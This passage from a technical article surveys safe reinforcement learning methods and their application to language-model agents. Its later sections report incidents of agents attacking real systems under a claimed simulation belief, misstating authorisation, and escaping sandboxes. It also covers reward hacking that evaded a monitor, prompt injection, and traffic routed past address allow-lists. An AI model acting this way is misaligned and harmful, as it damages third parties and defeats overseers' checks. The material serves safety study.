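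The main drawback is the amount of data needed. The researchers used between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. With too few samples, the ranges were so wide that either no shield could meet the limit or the agent earned low rewards. At 20,000 samples per combination, a grid with 225 cells and five actions would need 22.5 million samples. The designer must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability any of them can have.

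*RECREG* (2026) includes a mode that needs no model and learns directly how risky each action is. Its early estimates can be wrong, but they become accurate as learning continues. Another version learns a world model, and its guarantee holds only if that model is well calibrated. Such methods make shields easier to build, but the guarantee depends on how good the data are.

### Monitoring a certificate after deployment

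Even a good model can become wrong. Suppose a wet road reduces the car's maximum braking from 6 to 5 m/s². After one second of full braking from 12 m/s, the car is moving at 7 m/s instead of 6, and its calculated margin has fallen by 2 m when it should have stayed the same. With accurate sensors, a monitor can detect this mismatch from a single step.

Chance makes violations harder to detect, because a supermartingale certificate only requires a quantity not to rise on average, or to fall by some average amount. A single bad step therefore doesn't show that the certificate is invalid. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence by betting. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets at each step that the quantity will do worse than the certificate requires. As long as the certificate is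 valid, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by the same argument as for the gambler in the previous section. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long it runs.

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that climbs towards a target and slips backwards on a quarter of its steps. One possible bet raises the wealth by 30% after a slip and lowers it by 10% after a forward step, so the average change is zero. If a steeper slope makes the robot slip half the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 40 steps. But if the slip rate rises only from 25% to 26%, even the best bets take about 11,000 steps to get there.

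The experiments show similar delays. When a simulated building lost 12% of its heating, the best monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. With an 8% loss, the median was 3,043. In a water-tank system, the same monitor detected the most severe change in only 34 of 50 runs, after a median of 28,507 observations, or about eight hours if the system is observed once a second. In another test, the researchers weakened a controller by 5%. The weakened controller violated the certificate at every step, but each monitor detected the violation in fewer than half the runs.

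This kind of monitoring can detect slow changes, such as worn brakes, but it is too slow to prevent an imminent crash. It also only raises an alarm, and Giacobbe and colleagues leave connecting that alarm to a shield or a repair procedure for future work.

### Interventions that come too late or too often

A shield that doesn't look far enough ahead intervenes too late. If the car's shield only checked for a collision within the next second, it would let the car coast when it was 29 m away and travelling at 12 m/s. If the policy kept coasting, the shield would detect the danger only when the car was 5 m away, still at 12 m/s, and by then no action could prevent the crash.

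Looking further ahead takes more computation. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield for a two-player version of Snake. The shield calculates the risk of each turn while the snake moves towards the next crossing. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. At 20 steps, the slowest calculations took about three seconds, and near 30 steps they took minutes. Working out all the lost states in advance, as Alshiekh and colleagues do, removes the limit on how far the shield looks ahead, but it requires a model small enough to analyse completely.

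Overly strict shields cause the opposite problem. In Snake, a shield that blocked even slightly risky moves kept the snake away from some of its apples, which gave the rival time to collect its own apples and win.

A policy that does not account for its shield can also trigger repeated overrides, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the car starts 140 m away at 30 m/s and its policy always proposes coasting. The car coasts for a second, the shield brakes fully for two, the car coasts for another second, and the shield brakes fully for three more. The car stops with 2 m to spare, but the ride is jerky.

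One remedy is to keep the filter on during training, so that the policy encounters the overrides and learns to avoid those that reduce its reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* treats it as essential to use the same filter in training and deployment. Oh and colleagues proved that filtering need not reduce long-run performance. If the filter intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest safe set, the best policy under the filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, physics that don't change and training runs that start in safe states. In their tests on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, filtered agents committed no violations during training and earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones.

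### Safety as part of training

Other methods build safety into the training objective. Constrained reinforcement learning assigns a cost to each unsafe event and maximises reward subject to a limit on the average total cost. A common method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight while the average cost is above the limit.

The limit applies to an average, so it permits disasters in individual runs. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.001 per run, a policy that crashes once in 1,000 runs meets the limit. Some variants limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of runs, but Oh and colleagues point out that these also permit failures in individual runs. Most constrained methods meet the limit only once training has finished.

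Safe exploration methods aim to meet the limit during training as well. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates many versions of the physics that are consistent with what is known, and uses a policy only if it meets the cost limit in all of them. Suppose the best estimate of the car's maximum braking strength is 6, but 5.2 is also plausible. At 12 m/s, the car needs 18 m to stop with a strength of 6, and 12 + 6.8 + 1.6 = 20.4 m with 5.2. Full braking from 20 m away is enough only in the first case, so the policy has to brake earlier until the data rule out the second.

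To keep learning, the agent must also choose policies that pass through sufficiently uncertain situations. When no safe policy can provide enough new information, exploration ends. Vignola and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the policy meets the cost limit in every training run and ends up close to the best one that the agent can reach through safe changes. The safety part of the proof has three main conditions:

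- The random noise in the physics follows a normal distribution.
- The true physics differs from a known starting model by no more than a known amount.
- At least one policy is safe for every version of the physics that this starting model allows.

They argue that some prior knowledge of this kind is necessary, because without it nobody can certify even the first action as safe. The "high probability" applies only to meeting the limit on expected cost, so an individual run can still end in a collision. Vignola and colleagues leave a guarantee for every state to future work.

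In simulated pendulum and pole-balancing tasks, the method stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that used only the average prediction exceeded it in both. On a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres, a neural-network version of the method improved on its starting policy and kept collision costs within the limit. However, the formal guarantee covers only the statistical models used in the simulations.

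### Reliance on the shield

An agent that trains with a shield rarely experiences the accidents that the shield prevents, so it may not learn to avoid them. The Snake experiments measured this by testing each trained agent in 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
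| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

Without a shield, the agents that had trained with one did clearly worse. Penalties for blocked actions helped only partly, perhaps because the penalty comes several steps before the collision that blocking the action is meant to prevent. With a shield, all four agents performed about equally well.

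The usual answer is to keep the shield active during deployment. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) makes this argument for filters in general, and Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield that replaces actions must stay active after training. If the agent receives the reward for the replacement action, it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. *FAITH* (2026) deliberately leaves safety out of the task reward, trains a separate filter for it and deploys the policy and filter together.

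Leaving the shield on doesn't always solve the problem, but training without a shield doesn't make an agent safe either. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a grid world with slippery ground next to lava, an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

If the shield must eventually be removed, removing it gradually, as described earlier, can help. Carr and colleagues apply the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the agent starts to receive penalties for unsafe actions while the shield still blocks some of them.

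## Do these methods extend to language-model agents?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program lets it act through a computer. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to run a command or open a web page, for example. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This is the same closed loop as the braking car's, with the model as the policy and tool calls as its actions.

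Developers now train many of these models with reinforcement learning. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, describes how they first used it to teach models to solve mathematics and programming problems by writing one long answer, typically of 500 to 30,000 tokens, with a reward if the answer was right. Since 2024, they have also used it to teach models to fix software and browse the web. A run can now take more than 100 turns and 500,000 tokens, often with a reward only at the end, which makes credit assignment much harder than for the car.

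All three difficulties are more severe for language-model agents than for the car. The state includes files, websites and other people's accounts, along with whatever those people do next. The agent observes only the text that its tools return. A single run can last more than 2,000 actions, as in the incidents below.

### What the earlier methods would need

Most verification methods need a model of the dynamics. The car's model is two equations, but a model for a language-model agent would have to predict how every server responds and what people do after reading an email.

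Records of past runs can't fully replace such a model. Suppose an agent restarts a server in half its runs, for reasons missing from the records, and every run succeeds. Perhaps the runs with a restart would have failed without one, or the other runs would have failed with one. The records fit both explanations, so we can't tell from them whether restarting helps or harms on average. Zhang proves this with an equivalent example.

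Verifiers also need a bounded region of inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, and there is no useful equivalent of "distances between 20 and 30 m" for grouping them. A region of similarly worded messages could include both an instruction and its opposite, because adding "not" changes so little of the text, and it could leave out paraphrases that use entirely different words. A verifier could instead bound the numbers that represent each token inside the network, but most points in such a region don't correspond to any text.

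The third requirement is a formal specification. Whether an agent has followed the rule "never enter a system without its owner's permission" depends on who owns the system and what they have agreed to. A program can check "connect only to these three addresses", but that is a different rule.

The network itself is another obstacle, because language models rely on attention layers. For each token, an attention layer calculates a weighted average over the text so far:

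output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Here vᵢ is the value that token i contributes, and the softmax function turns the scores sᵢ into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two tokens, both with a value of 10, and each score lies between −2 and 2. The output is exactly 10 because the weights add up to 1. But interval arithmetic bounds each weight between 0.018 and 0.982 and treats the two weights as unrelated, so it puts the output between 0.36 and 19.64.

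A verifier can get better bounds by using the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. But softmax is curved everywhere, so the verifier can't handle it exactly by splitting it into on and off cases, as it can with a ReLU. Marzari and colleagues note that these networks also take histories of varying length as input, which existing methods struggle to represent. Large language models are also much larger, with billions of parameters, while the largest attention network in the emergency-braking experiments had 1.73 million.

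### Agents that treated the real internet as a simulation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined four serious failures in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, the agent's task was to find a secret piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The instructions also didn't list which systems it was allowed to attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

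In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the agent used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated.

Publishing the package was an attack if the internet was real, but it harmed nobody if the internet was simulated. Much of the text that tools return looks the same in these two states, just as the car's camera frame at 20 m looks the same whether the car is moving at 4 or 12 m/s.

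But the frame contains no information about speed, while many of the agent's observations were evidence for one state. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% probability that the internet is real, and each of ten independent observations is twice as likely if it is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of 91%.

In the actual run, the agent instead became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic's researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model about this. It acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers soon after it decided to publish the package, in about 15% by action 250, and in almost none by the time it published.

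The researchers also showed each tool output, without the preceding text, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly concluded this in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the copies hadn't read the instructions that called the exercise a simulation. But the researchers also reran the decision to publish with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, yet still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It stopped using its original route only when told explicitly that the host was on the public internet.

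An internal research model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. This conclusion is harder to test because no observation could distinguish a perfect replica from the real internet. The belief-support shields described earlier handle this case by permitting an action only if it is safe in every possible state. They would block publishing malware even if the probability that the internet is real were only 1%.

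Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company's website but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because its name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. It couldn't observe whether the company had given permission. When asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when then asked who had authorised it, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried and failed to abandon the task, then broke into another organisation's system.

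### Anthropic's explanation

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described three of these cases. The company then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on those statements. The September assessment finds that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

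Anthropic found no single root cause. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to conclude that it is in one whenever it is uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by concluding that it was in a simulation. But the rate fell during training, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded the habit consistently.

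The clearest evidence comes from exercises that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic left these out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now considers this a mistake. Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, and a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8.

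Run length also mattered, because an agent's input includes its own earlier text. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems in its task. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the text, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

Newer models took severely harmful actions less often, but still in about a third of runs. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke these actions, so the rates don't predict how often they would occur in ordinary use. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

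### Instructions hidden in text

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read. This resembles the mirror placed in front of the car's obstacle, since the attacker changes the world and the agent observes it accurately. The model receives the page's text and the user's instructions as tokens in the same sequence. Labels can mark where each part came from, and training can teach the model to respect them, but this doesn't guarantee that it always will.

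In the state-adversarial model described earlier, the perturbation set would have to include every text the attacker could write. The certificates in that section cover only small changes to an observation, so they don't help here.

Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 measured how strongly added text can affect an agent. The researchers reran the moment when it found the real company:

| Added text | Accessed the company's system | Tried to change data, bypass a login or scan for weaknesses |
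|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice in the system's output that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The notice reduced access by two-thirds even though it came from the website, not the operator. A false notice granting permission would arrive through the same channel. These texts all encouraged caution or had no effect, so the figures don't measure how often attacks succeed.

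Text from the wrong source can also override a user's request. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Even a defence that stops 99% of attempts offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying, because small risks add up.

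### How reliability falls with task length

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, not the time the agent takes. METR fits a curve to results from more than 100 software tasks, and the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

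GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. If its chance of failing were the same for every minute of human work, it would succeed 80% of the time on 44-minute tasks, and 99% of the time only on two-minute tasks.

The actual pattern is less regular. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Success therefore depends heavily on the particular task, and repeated success on one task is weak evidence of success on another of the same length.

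METR (2026) noted in January 2026 that few of its tasks were still difficult for the latest models, and by May it considered its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Its tasks also have clear goals that a program can score, and agents do worse on messier work. A time horizon measures success rather than safety, since an agent can complete a task by breaking a rule. METR's reviewers therefore check runs for reward hacking before publishing results.

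### Rewarding only the next step

Longer tasks also make reward hacking harder to detect, because steps that each look harmless can form a plan to exploit the reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a training method that removes the incentive for such plans.

Instead of the discounted sum of all rewards, MONA maximises only

immediate reward + approval

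The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without observing what follows. The method amounts to setting γ to 0 and adding the approval to the reward. Ignoring later rewards would be dangerous for the braking car, but here the overseer's approval takes expected later effects into account. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer recognises each step as useful.

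Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on other tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.
- A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, which a monitor didn't detect. With MONA, it did not.
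- In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera ended the run. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write the expected answers into its program. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. If approval depends on outcomes, multi-step reward hacking can return. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on decisions by a frozen copy of the model, the agent again learned to hide the nationality in its summary.

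MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found move 37 from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a move that experts first took for a mistake. Letting the agent plan a few steps ahead can improve its performance but makes reward hacking more likely. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient for most purposes.

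The quality of the approval also matters. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined data that the original team had released for a neural-network version of the grid world. In those data, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval led to none and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned estimate, the best resulting agent never hacked its reward but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to insufficient training, since these tests used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at its task also has few opportunities to hack its reward, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that MONA with learned approval prevents it.

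### Rewards computed from observations

The blocked camera illustrates Alex Turner's argument in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019). If a reward function depends only on what an agent currently observes, even a perfect judge of images can't tell which state the agent has brought about, because different states can produce the same observation. A robot rewarded for seeing blue might gather blue blocks, but if it has blue paint, it might paint everything instead.

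Turner concluded that a reward function can't be judged without knowing the environment. In a complicated environment, perhaps no reward of this kind would make good behaviour the best strategy. Turner assumes a farsighted agent that finds the best strategy and can't observe the full state. The argument doesn't apply if people grade whole sequences of observations.

Turner later withdrew the argument because it treated reward as a goal that the agent pursues. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains that, during training, reward strengthens whatever calculations led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts away rubbish, training strengthens the robot's tendency to find and remove rubbish. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, training hasn't strengthened any tendency to press it, even if the robot can predict what the button does. Some algorithms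 are guaranteed to find the strategy with the highest reward, but only under conditions, such as trying every action, that real agents don't meet.

The essay left open what happens when training starts from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Højmark and colleagues tested this in 2026 on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents saying that graders reward one programming style while another authority, such as the user, prefers a different one. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy uses the style its graders supposedly reward more than the other copy does, the model is following its graders.

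This difference tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the other authorities' influence changed much less. In a test of honesty, what the model had read about the grader affected its willingness to break a promise far more in the later version than in the earlier one. This suggests that a model can come to pursue reward, at least partly, though the test doesn't show whether the model values reward for its own sake.

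Turner's original point about information doesn't depend on this dispute. If two states produce the same observation, an agent can't learn to prefer one over the other from a reward based only on that observation.

### Checking tool calls

Since nobody can verify a large language model, engineers can try to constrain what it does. A separate program can act as a shield, checking every tool call against a formal rule. The rule might be that the agent connects only to listed addresses, or that it sends nothing outside the company after reading a confidential file. The second rule depends on the agent's past actions, so the program needs a small automaton to record whether the agent has read such a file.

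As with any shield, only the checker has to be proved correct, and the rule then holds whatever the model writes. However, the guarantee covers only what the checker can observe. The internal research model reached the internet by routing its traffic through the exercise's own machines, so a list of permitted addresses that included those machines might not have stopped it.

Learned monitors can judge actions that nobody has written a precise rule for, but they offer no guarantee. Anthropic tested a classifier that blocks risky actions in its coding product. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Another monitor, which reviews records after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

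### Probabilistic models of runs

Engineers can also apply probabilistic model checking to an agent by grouping its situations into a few states and estimating the transition probabilities from past runs. The accuracy of the result depends on how well those states and estimates represent the agent's behavior.

The internal research model shows how large the resulting error can be. It stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 94% chance of stopping within 500 actions. If the same tendency determined every decision, that chance could remain near 5.5%. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

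The reminder experiment raises the same problem. A state called "reminded of the rules" would be too coarse, because the chance of stopping depended on how many turns had passed since the reminder.

### Sandboxing

A sandbox isolates an agent's computer from other systems. If the isolation holds, nothing the agent does can affect the outside world through that computer. This invariant depends only on the sandbox.

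The difficulty is making sure the isolation holds. Configuration errors caused the four incidents, and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt training and evaluation runs if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

Isolation also can't protect against an agent whose work requires outside access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it access.
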